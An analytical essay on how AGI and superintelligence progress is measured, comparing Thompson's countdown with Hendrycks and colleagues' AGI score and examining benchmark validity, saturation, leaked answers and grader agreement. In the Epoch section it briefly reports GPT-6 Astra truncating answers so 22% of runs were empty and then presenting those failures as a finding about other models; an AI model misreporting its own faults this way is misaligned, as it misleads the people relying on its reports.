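Thompson raised *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* to 48% when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The countdown stood at 95% at that time. Both scores measure progress toward human-level AI, not superintelligence.

Thompson keeps one running total for the whole field, robots included, so the 95% is not a score for GPT-5. The step to 95% came from Gemini Robotics 1.5, a Google DeepMind system that controls robots. In his response to the paper, Thompson compares GPT-5 with o3, the OpenAI model that had taken the countdown to 88% in December 2024. Every entry adds to the total before it, so 48% and 88% are not quite scores for single models either. GPT-4 raised the countdown six points, from 42% to 48%, and eight of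 the first 42 points came from Gato, a 2022 system that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

| | Countdown | *A Definition of AGI* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48% | 27% | 21 points |
| GPT-5 (o3 for the countdown) | 88% | 57% | 31 points |
| Share of the remaining distance covered between the two | 77% | 41% | |

The two scores also imply different rates of progress. After GPT-4, AI gained 40 of the 52 points it still lacked on the countdown, but only 30 of the 73 it lacked by the paper's method.

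Thompson and Fourati both quote 58% for GPT-5, presumably from an earlier version of the paper. The ten domain scores in the current version add up to 57%.

### Ten domains with ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from more than a century of test results by looking at which abilities tend to go together in people, and most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow it to some degree. The paper gives each broad ability ten points and divides it into narrower abilities, each with tasks or thresholds.

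For arithmetic, a model can earn both available points by getting more than 95% of a set of school word problems right, provided it has not memorized them. For induction, the testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. A model gets no points if it does worse than the median person, one point if it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and two points if it does better than that. It takes the puzzles once in words and once in pictures, so induction is worth four points. Other tests are timed, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute.

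| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Some thresholds are harsh. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a model has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces. A model that scored 95% on four of them and 79% on the fifth would get zero. GPT-5 also got zero points for visual reasoning.

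### Where GPT-5 lost 43 points

The largest single loss is the ten points for storing long-term memories. In the tests, the AI learns how a user likes to sign off emails, reads a 3,000-word story or sees a list of 10 to 20 words. After 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, it has to apply the preference, explain the plot or recall at least 90% of the words. The testers start a new session and switch off external tools. GPT-5 scored zero because it does not learn from its conversations in any lasting way.

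Developers can work around this by giving a model a very long text, such as a company's entire code, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them here. They argue that long texts are expensive to process and that using them fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. That seems right for a model that has to learn a job over time, but it is less clear how to treat a memory feature built into the product. By April 2025 ChatGPT could refer to a user's past conversations, though OpenAI warned that it did not retain every detail. The paper bans external tools and gives internet search as its example, so a grader has to decide whether stored notes about a user count as a tool or as memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* lists the conditions for testing memory among the choices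 that the method leaves open.

Memory storage explains only part of the difference from Thompson's figure of 88%. With full marks for it, GPT-5 would have 67%, still 21 points short. The next largest loss is seven points for speed. GPT-5 got its points for reading, writing and arithmetic but none for the other seven speed tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. It lost another four points for hallucinations, which are confident statements that are false. To earn those four points, a model must answer the questions in SimpleQA, a factual test, without looking anything up and hallucinate on less than 5% of them.

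Thompson agrees that current AI is poor at learning from experience. In November 2025, when Google DeepMind published a design for models that keep learning after training, he raised the countdown from 95% to 96%. In September 2026, with the countdown at 98%, he named adaptive learning as one of three remaining gaps, along with embodiment (the ability to act through a body) and sensory grounding, so all three had to share the last two points. He and Hendrycks and colleagues seem to see the same weakness, but they give it very different weights.

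### Thompson's objections

Thompson published a critique of *A Definition of AGI* on 16 October 2025. He first objects that the paper compares AI with a well-educated adult instead of the median human, which raises the standard just as AI is about to meet the old one. He has a point about the standard, since the paper describes a score of 100% as mastery across all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree implies.

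GPT-5 would still fall short under a lower standard, though, because many of its failures are on things the median human does without effort, such as moving a mouse or remembering what someone told them the day before. On the Raven puzzles, where the paper does require the 90th percentile, giving full marks for median performance would add at most two points to GPT-5's score.

Thompson's second objection is to the CHC theory, which he calls highly controversial. He quotes the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, as saying that general intelligence, or *g*, is "a statistical artifact". Thompson finds it strange to base a definition of general intelligence on a theory whose leading proponent doubts that general intelligence exists.

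Defenders of the score would probably reply that it doesn't need *g*, because the paper uses the theory as a list of abilities to test and adds up the results. The paper also says that correlations between abilities in people may not hold in AI, and gives this as a reason for equal weights. But that possibility weakens the case for these particular ten domains, because psychologists separated them by studying correlations between people's test scores. If AI has different correlations, it might need different domains. For example, averaging the three memory domains into one and weighting the resulting eight domains equally would raise GPT-5 from 57% to about 65%, but GPT-4 only from 27% to 29%.

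*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the paper with taking its domains from a theory that the paper's proponents cannot revise. This is too generous, because McGrew, one of those proponents, has helped revise the theory for years.

Thompson's third objection is that the paper leaves out the body. Hendrycks and colleagues left it out deliberately, to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. A reader of the countdown had similarly argued to Thompson that Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on being able to move. Thompson answered that Hawking had more than two decades of full physical ability before his illness weakened him, and that the major intelligence tests for children include handling blocks and toys. These are reasons to think a human mind needs a body to develop, but they don't show that a mind that developed differently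 needs one to be general.

The theory that Thompson rejects supports him on this point. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory domains in McGrew's version of the theory, including touch, smell and motor skill. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped all six, but adding them back would widen the gap between the two scores. GPT-5 has no body, and if it scored zero on all six, its average over 16 domains would fall to about 36%. Embodiment therefore cannot explain why Thompson's figure for the same model is higher.

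He also accuses the paper of bias because its authors include a long-time critic of AI from New York University, evidently Gary Marcus. Marcus is one of 33 authors, and at least one other, Adam Khoja, is optimistic. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja and Laura Hiscott write that the rest of the way to AGI will mostly take ordinary research and engineering. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some AI will score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

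That forecast can be settled only if someone keeps scoring new models. In August 2026 the paper's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published a later score by the full method. Fourati gives figures for newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but derives them from 17 benchmarks instead of the paper's tests. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still uses the 2025 scores. The 57% is therefore a score for an old model, and comparing it with the countdown's current 99% would be a mistake.

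### Four dates for 100%

The countdown has a long enough history to show how its numbers behave:

| Date | Countdown |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | 20% |
| May 2022 | 39% |
| December 2023 | 64% |
| December 2024 | 88% |
| January 2026 | 97% |
| September 2026 | 99% |

It rose by 25 points during 2023, 24 during 2024, 8 during 2025 and 3 in the first eleven months of 2026. The readers' extrapolations date from 2023, when it was rising fastest, and two of them came from GPT-4 itself:

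| Extrapolation | Date given for 100% | Countdown at that date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| A reader's polynomial fit, July 2023 | October 2026 | 99% |
| Another reader's chart, October 2023 | July 2026 | 98% |
| GPT-4, December 2023 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

GPT-4's second prediction was further off than its first, even though it had six more months of data. The countdown had jumped between the two predictions, and GPT-4's predicted date moved forward by almost half a year.

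The most cautious reader's forecast missed by only one point. However, the countdown has been at 96% or more since November 2025, so any later date would have missed by at most four points. The one-point miss also doesn't show how late the forecast is, because nobody knows how long the last point will take.

AI kept improving while the countdown slowed. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the countdown stayed at 94%. In September 2026 Thompson logged a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and again left the countdown unchanged. The remaining points were mostly for robots and learning, so further progress in reasoning could add almost nothing. The extrapolations assumed that a point would be as easy to earn in 2026 as in 2023, so they were in effect forecasts of how Thompson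 would award points.

He has not always followed his own conditions for raising the countdown. In March 2023 he wrote that it could not reach 60% without physical embodiment. He moved it past 60% that December because of the release of Gemini Ultra, a model with no body, although researchers had connected language models to several robots by then. In February 2025 he wrote that the countdown would hit 100% as soon as multimodal models and humanoid robots came together. In July 2026 Google DeepMind announced a model that controls entire humanoid robots, and he set the countdown to 98%. This was more careful than going to 100%, since the robots still failed at many tasks, but a reader who had relied on his earlier note would have expected 100%.

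He has not changed the old percentages. The figures from October 2023 onward are the same in a March 2025 copy of the countdown as on the current page. He has added an entry dated December 2024 about a device that detects smells and deleted one from 2023 that dismissed a rumour about AGI at OpenAI, but neither edit changed the total.

### Lies, coffee and flat-pack furniture

Besides the log, *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* has a table of 15 abilities of the median human. One is truthfulness, which Thompson describes as grounded in accepted truth "without confabulation or hallucination". In October 2026 he marked this ability as met after comparing a model's hallucination rate with research on how often people lie.

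The rates of lying and hallucination measure different failures. Lying is hiding a known truth, while hallucinating is producing a falsehood with no sign that anything is wrong. A model that often lies may still rarely hallucinate, just as someone who lies about liking a present may still be reliable about train times.

The false-statement rates of models and people also lack a common unit. Suppose a model gives a false answer to 5 of every 100 factual questions, and a person makes 500 statements a day, two of which are lies. The person does much better than the model if the person's score is the share of statements that are lies (0.4% against the model's 5%), but much worse if it is the share of days with at least one lie (100%).

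A fairer baseline would be how often ordinary people confidently give wrong answers to the same questions, including honest mistakes. People misremember a lot, so a model might well pass, and Thompson's verdict could be right even though his comparison doesn't support it. *A Definition of AGI* sets a fixed limit of 5%, so how often people are wrong doesn't matter under its standard.

The countdown stayed at 99% when the item was marked as met. An older guide on the same page places truthfulness at around 50% of the way to AGI. The countdown passed 50% in July 2023, more than three years before the item was marked as met.

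The coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, has a similar history. It requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The guide places this ability at around 80% on the countdown. The countdown passed 80% in September 2024, and that month Thompson logged a video of a humanoid robot making coffee, but questioned whether it had worked out for itself how to use the available tools. In his table, he ticks the ability only for 2026.

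Furniture assembly is ticked as met in the 2026 column of the page's table, but notes from November 2026 list it as open. Thompson had explained in July that it was open because Google DeepMind's robot screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts, well below what a median human can do. Touch is also ticked in the table, although the notes list temperature and texture, two of the three things it covers, as unsolved. Thompson may have filled in the 2026 column as a forecast for the year, but its heading gives only the date.

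A plain count would give a different total. If AI lacked only furniture assembly and touch, it would have 13 of the 15 abilities in the table, or 87%.

### Would a second scorer agree?

Thompson assessed different things from Hendrycks and colleagues, so we can't tell from the gap between 88% and 57% how consistent either scorer is. Measuring inter-rater reliability, the extent to which scorers agree, would require two people to score the same items from the same evidence without seeing each other's answers.

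The simplest measure is the share of items to which both give the same status. This can be misleading, because two people who mark nearly everything orange will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two scorers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each scorer used each status as many times as before but assigned the statuses at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

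Take an invented example with 50 items. Scorer A has the same totals as Thompson's superintelligence list: 2 green, 36 orange and 12 red, with red for items that have no progress. Scorer B is stricter about orange and wants part of the thing to exist already. They differ on 20 items, which A marks orange and B marks red:

| | B: green | B: orange | B: red | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: green | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
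| A: orange | 0 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| A: red | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total for B | 2 | 16 | 32 | 50 |

They agree on 2 + 16 + 12 = 30 items, or 60%. The agreement to expect by chance is

$$p_e = \frac{2 \times 2 + 36 \times 16 + 12 \times 32}{50^2} = \frac{964}{2500} \approx 0.386$$

so kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.600 - 0.386}{1 - 0.386} \approx 0.35$$

This is better than chance but far from agreement. A common variant of kappa gives half credit for neighbouring statuses, since confusing orange with red is a smaller mistake than confusing green with red. Here that variant is only 0.38.

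If both scorers published only the number of green items, each would report 2/50, which would hide their disagreement. If orange items counted for half a point, A would score 40% and B would score 20%.

Scorers can disagree even more when their totals are equal. Suppose B also gave 2 green, 36 orange and 12 red, but none of B's red items were red for A. The two scorers would publish identical summaries while disagreeing on 24 of the 50 items, and kappa would be about −0.14.

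Neither Thompson nor Hendrycks and colleagues appear to have published a test of whether different graders would give the same model similar scores, and the other trackers don't seem to have either. The Singularity Index comes closest by reporting the spread of its experts' estimates, but those experts don't grade a shared list of items. Hendrycks and colleagues say that different people could issue their own AGI scores and that readers can judge whether the grading is reasonable. Their numerical thresholds should lead graders to similar scores on arithmetic or the Raven puzzles. Graders are less certain to agree on whether a model has grasped the gist of a film, or whether ChatGPT's stored notes count as memory.

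A second person could test Thompson's superintelligence list by assigning the statuses again, using only his definitions of the colours and the log with his statuses removed. For the countdown, that person could assign points to each dated event without seeing Thompson's percentages. They might well give Gato two points instead of eight, and reach a total other than 48% for GPT-4.

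## Benchmark scores as evidence of superhuman ability

Thompson has one rule that a second scorer could apply without judgment. If a model scores above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and above 90% on GPQA, two sets of expert-level questions, he considers it likely to be an ASI system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the first to meet both thresholds, with 53.1% and 91.3%. In *Special edition*, a newsletter issue he sent within hours of the model's release in February, Thompson (2026) called it an early ASI system.

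The top of the same email listed AGI at 97% and ASI at 0/50, with no movement expected until after AGI. Under the rule, superintelligence had already arrived, even though his countdown put AI slightly below the level of the average person. Opus 4.6 scored 2 out of 5 on the latest set of his own test prompts, the same as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

### The two tests and their answer keys

HLE consists of multiple-choice and short-answer questions in dozens of subjects, including mathematics and the humanities. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, presents it as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organizers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. This selection helps explain why OpenAI's GPT-4o initially scored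 2.7% and its o1 model 8%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) puts human experts' scores at about 90% in their own fields.

GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry. When its makers tested it on people in 2023, specialists got about 65% right in their own subject. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, even with web access and half an hour per question. Opus 4.6's 91.3% is for GPQA Diamond, the smaller set that AGI.CLOCK uses. Specialists score around 70% on that set, so Opus 4.6 did better than experts in their own subjects, at least on this test.

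Thompson thinks both answer keys contain many mistakes, which he estimates limit the possible score to about 51.3% on HLE and about 80% on GPQA. If he is right, his 50% threshold for HLE makes sense, because it is close to the highest score a model could get. But a model that answered every GPQA question correctly would score about 80% and fail his rule.

A model can score above such a ceiling only by giving the same wrong answers as the key. Opus 4.6 was above both ceilings at release, and in November 2026 Thompson recorded an HLE score of 74.2%, with tools, for Claude Fable 5.2. If 48.7% of the key were wrong, Fable 5.2 would have had to match nearly half of the wrong answers. Luck could produce some matches on multiple-choice questions, but hardly that many. Either the model had seen the key or, as seems more likely, Thompson's ceiling is much too low. If the ceiling is too low, 50% was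 never close to a perfect score, and the rule loses its best justification.

### Results on whole jobs

Thompson's definition of ASI requires expert-level performance in practically any field. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to testing that than an exam does, because it consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, 3D design, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's.

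The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Opus 4.6, the model that passed Thompson's rule, an automation rate of 4.17%, meaning that its work fell short of the professional's on about 96% of the projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, but its work still had obvious faults, such as crude prongs on a redesigned engagement ring. GPT-5.5, which had scored 6.3%, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was made with an image generator instead of rendered from its own 3D model, which was untextured and misshapen.

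In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. That is closer to professional level than it looks, because a second professional of equal skill would score only somewhat above 50%. The index counts work as a success if evaluators rate it at least as good as the original professional's, so the second professional would succeed on half of the projects, plus half of any ties. But 41.3% is an average, and Fable 5.2 may nearly always do well on some projects and hardly ever on others. A system with expert ability in practically any field would have to do well on nearly all of them.

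Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In the October round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models on 11 tasks by the standards they would apply to an employee. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria. Hong and colleagues count that as a failure because they would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

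In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported the next round in November. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

The result is less damning than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had removed a chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, models will always fail the remaining tasks. Still, a system that was expert in practically any field should be able to do the work of a small research group, and Fable 5.2 can't yet do that unaided.

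In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) called the same model "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. This is close to Thompson's definition of ASI, apart from the restriction to computer work. Thompson had called a weaker model ASI nine months earlier.

### Construct validity

The difference between exam marks and finished work raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. HLE may be a good test of the ability to answer hard academic questions, but Thompson's rule uses it as a test of general expertise, which would also include performing surgery, negotiating a contract and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.

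Weak evidence of validity is common. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They found that:

- 78.2% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested
- 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured that ability
- 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline
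- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks

These percentages are approximate because judging a benchmark's validity is a matter of opinion. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only 0.52 on a variant of kappa.

One way to check validity is to compare tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give results that move together (convergent validity) and should be distinguishable from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2, the HLE score rose by a factor of 1.4 and the automation rate on the RLI by a factor of about ten. Both tests rank the newer model higher, but anyone who had only the HLE scores would have badly underestimated how much more freelance work it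 could do.

### Leaked answers

A high score is also weak evidence of ability if the model had access to the answers. Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, and a model that can search the web can find them during the test. Bean and colleagues point out that models do noticeably worse on new questions written in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school word problems, probably because leaks had raised their scores on the original.

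*Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, describes how the company blocked websites known to discuss the exam when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Another Claude model then checked the transcripts for answers that had come from such sources, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases as wrong. These measures deal with answers found during the test, but they can't remove what the model learned in training. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions unpublished, which helps with both problems.

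### The same model under different conditions

Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on HLE without tools and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code. Thompson's rule doesn't specify which score to use. Powerdrill's *Can Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex Break 40%* notes that Opus 4.6 scored 53.1% with tools. A week after that model's release, Live Science reported that the highest score so far was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, presumably because it counted only results without tools. By that count, no model had yet met the threshold in Thompson's rule.

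LayerLens' *Claude Opus 4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam* reports only 18.6% for the same model. Tools alone are unlikely to explain the 34-point difference, since they added only eight points for Mythos Preview. Other settings, such as how long the model could reason before answering, probably mattered too.

The set-up can affect scores just as much at the top of a scale. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the best models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, less than Fable 5.2's 79%.

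MindStudio explains that the adapter used with an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Using such an adapter can be fair if the finished product works the same way. The problem was that OpenAI compared the resulting 99.9% score with scores that older models had earned without that help. A customer choosing a product may care most about the adapted result, but the standard result is better for comparing models.

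Scores can also depend on the method of grading. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the RLI and calibrated it on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the 6.3% from human evaluators. Grading a 3D model properly requires opening it in professional software and inspecting it, which AI judges do badly for the same reasons that AI workers do. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so its errors would matter less for comparing them than for a claim of superhuman ability.

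### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to the 97.6% that Thompson recorded in September 2026. A model twice as good at mathematics could gain at most 2.4 points there. Latent Space described GPT-6 Astra as "completely saturating" both that tier and ARC-AGI-3.

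Errors in the answer key can be as large as even that margin. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI's corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. Such errors do little harm while models are far from the top score, because they affect all models about equally. They do much more harm near the top score, where a model can lose as many points for a right answer as for a wrong one. Epoch AI also reviews other groups' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, of the eight it had just reviewed in October 2026, Epoch AI verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to decide on four.

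Saturation shows progress, since a model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath is a better mathematician than one that solves 5% of it. But a saturated test can no longer measure how much better later models are, just when their developers begin to describe them as superhuman.

### Which humans?

Whether a score counts as superhuman depends on which people it is compared with. The 90% that Live Science reports for Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is what experts score on questions in their own fields. Nobody is an expert in dozens of subjects, so no individual would come near 90% on the whole exam.

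Suppose an exam covers ten fields equally, and each of ten experts scores 90% in their own field and 5% in the others. Each expert's total is

$$\frac{90 + 9 \times 5}{10} = 13.5\%$$

If each question goes to the right expert, the group scores 90%. Fable 5.2's 74.2% would then be more than five times any one person's score, but still well below the group's. Thompson's definition requires expert level in practically any field, so the group is the right comparison. Fable 5.2 hasn't reached that level even on the exam his rule uses.

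The conditions also have to match. A model with web search should face experts with web search, and with enough time to use it.

### Questions without known answers

Even with these repairs, HLE contains only questions with known solutions, which is a limit that matters especially for superintelligence. An answer that corrected an error in the key would lose marks. A perfect score would be remarkable, since it would show that a model matches the combined knowledge of the people who wrote the questions, but not that the model exceeds it.

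In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted a prediction that HLE might be saturated within 12 months, "effectively surpassing expert-level technical knowledge and reasoning capability". A year later, the best scores were still around 50%. Even a perfect score would only have shown that a model matched the experts' knowledge, not that it surpassed it.

Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check don't have this limit. Mathematicians can state a conjecture that none of them can prove, and a computer can check a proof of it line by line. An AI system that finds a proof has done something no human had managed, although sometimes only because few people had tried. A company that announces the problems its system solved may not mention the ones it failed to solve. This kind of test works best in mathematics and programming, since nobody has an equally quick way to check a new economic policy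 or a theory of history.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) produces such problems automatically. A language model invents a rule, such as "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each atomic element", and writes out the sequence H, H, L, B, B, C, ... The program reveals more terms until no other rule of similar simplicity fits them. The model being tested then has to continue the sequence. Since the process begins with the rule, nobody has to solve the puzzle to know the answer.

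The difficulty of a puzzle is a number of bits,

$$Kt = \min_p \left\{ c(p) + \log_2 \tau(p) \right\}$$

where $p$ is a hint that leads a small reference model to the right continuation. The first term, $c(p)$, measures how much information the hint adds to the visible sequence, and $\tau(p)$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the small model processes to reach the answer. Each additional bit doubles the estimated work of searching for the solution.

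Of 151 puzzles, 51 passed every check with the main reference model. The twelve models tested did worse as difficulty rose (correlation −0.79). For the strongest, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell below one third at a difficulty of 190 bits, and the hardest puzzle was at 380 bits. The small reference model could therefore confirm answers that much stronger models couldn't find.

This leaves plenty of room for systems to score higher than today's models, but only on one narrow skill. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test consists entirely of sequences, in English and mostly from Western culture, and that it has few difficult puzzles. A system that solved them all would be extraordinarily good at finding hidden rules, but might still be bad at other work, such as medicine.

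### Speed and cost

A machine can also be superhuman by doing ordinary expert work much faster or more cheaply. Genewein and colleagues include speed in their standard for ASI. Human knowledge doesn't limit how far speed and cost can be measured, so testers can keep measuring them after quality scores have saturated.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7%, taking about 75 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that the newer GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task.

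Both results compare AI with AI. To show superhuman speed, a tester would also need to time people doing the same tasks to the same standard. The quality must be equal because a faster answer doesn't show greater ability if it's wrong. On most RLI projects, testers can't yet make this comparison because the AI's work isn't good enough.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve to the model's success rate as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Unlike a percentage, it has no maximum, and its units are easy to understand.

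In August 2025 METR put GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, meaning that it succeeded about 50% of the time on METR's kinds of task when they were long enough to take people that long. The figure isn't a limit on how long GPT-5 could work. Nor does it show that GPT-5 could do any two-hour job, because it covers only METR's kinds of task and a 50% success rate is far too low for most employers.

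The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that this assumption doesn't hold on the RLI, where models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

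Longer horizons are also harder to measure, because someone has to pay people to do tasks that take weeks or months. A task that no human can do has no human completion time, so the scale has no upper limit in theory but in practice covers only tasks that humans can complete.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids human times altogether. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale with the linking method of Ho and colleagues, who estimate an ability $C$ for each model, along with a difficulty $D$ and a slope $a$ for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

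$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

With a slope of 0.2, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one that is ten points better scores 88%. Scores then saturate, so going from 20 to 30 points above the difficulty raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%. The index can keep rising as long as people keep making harder benchmarks to take over from the saturated ones.

Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and says that a score means nothing on its own. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra entered at 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October 2026, Fable 5.1 was at 166, tied with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and just behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. A model's score can change even if the model doesn't, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale as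 new results come in. In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra took the top places.

When the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Extrapolating from that, the 16-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would mean a horizon about nine times as long, or about 20 hours, but the relation may have changed.

The ECI can show which of two models is better long after both have saturated the older tests, but no point on its scale marks the level of expert humans or superintelligence. Adding one would be difficult because some tests that are easy for people are hard for AI, and vice versa, so a single scale of difficulty can't fit both. The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks, some of which developers may have specifically trained their models to pass. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index in November, but 17 points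 apart when Epoch AI's staff graded them on their own work.

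## Discoveries and deployments as evidence

A discovery can be judged without a human baseline, but it supports an item like Thompson's #6, the first new discovery, only if it is true and new. Readers also need to know how much of the work people did, and whether the system could do anything comparable in another field, before they can conclude much about AI.

### Proofs and planets

Claimed discoveries are easiest to verify in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof written in the formal language Lean, so nobody has to trust the AI or its developer. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended problem, and Erdős stated some of his problems loosely. Before GPT-5.2 solved Erdős problem #728 in January 2026, the community around the Erdős problem website had to work out what Erdős probably meant. Terence Tao wrote that the solution was in the spirit of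 the problem "as reconstructed" by that community.

Outside mathematics, a prediction that new observations could contradict is a good substitute. *Did Claude Help an Amateur Astronomer Discover a New Planet?* (Wright, 2026) describes how Pavel Rabtsevich, a product manager in Spain with no training in astronomy, searched the brightness records of more than 126,000 stars observed by TESS, a NASA space telescope. With Claude and other AI tools, he found a star about 116 light-years away that dims slightly every 3.18 days, as it would if a planet about 1.4 times the size of Earth kept passing in front of it.

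A search of 126,000 stars is bound to produce false alarms. If one star in 10,000 gave a convincing false signal, there would be about 13. Rabtsevich therefore had Claude predict the dips in each of three years' data from the other two years, and the predictions were right every time. He also published the times when dips should appear when TESS watched the star again, from 31 October to 26 November. The new observations should cover about eight predicted dips. Each dip lasts about two hours out of every 76, so a random dip would have only about a 3% chance of coming at a predicted time. Thompson expects the results around January 2027.

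On 6 November NASA's TESS team added the signal to its list of planet candidates, along with a second signal from the same star. NASA's software had found an orbital period within 0.29 seconds of the one Rabtsevich published. That makes a mistake in his calculations unlikely, although both analyses presumably used many of the same old observations.

If the predicted dips don't appear, the claim is wrong. If they do, the signal is real, but something other than a planet could be causing it, since two stars that eclipse each other also produce dips at regular intervals. *A Sub-Earth-Sized TESS Planet Candidate* (Tripp, 2026) reports a candidate that passed this kind of test, with dips appearing at the predicted times in 2026 data that weren't used in the search. But the signal comes from a pair of stars less than one TESS pixel apart, and a standard tool gives a 26% chance of a false positive,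 mainly because the planet may orbit the other star.

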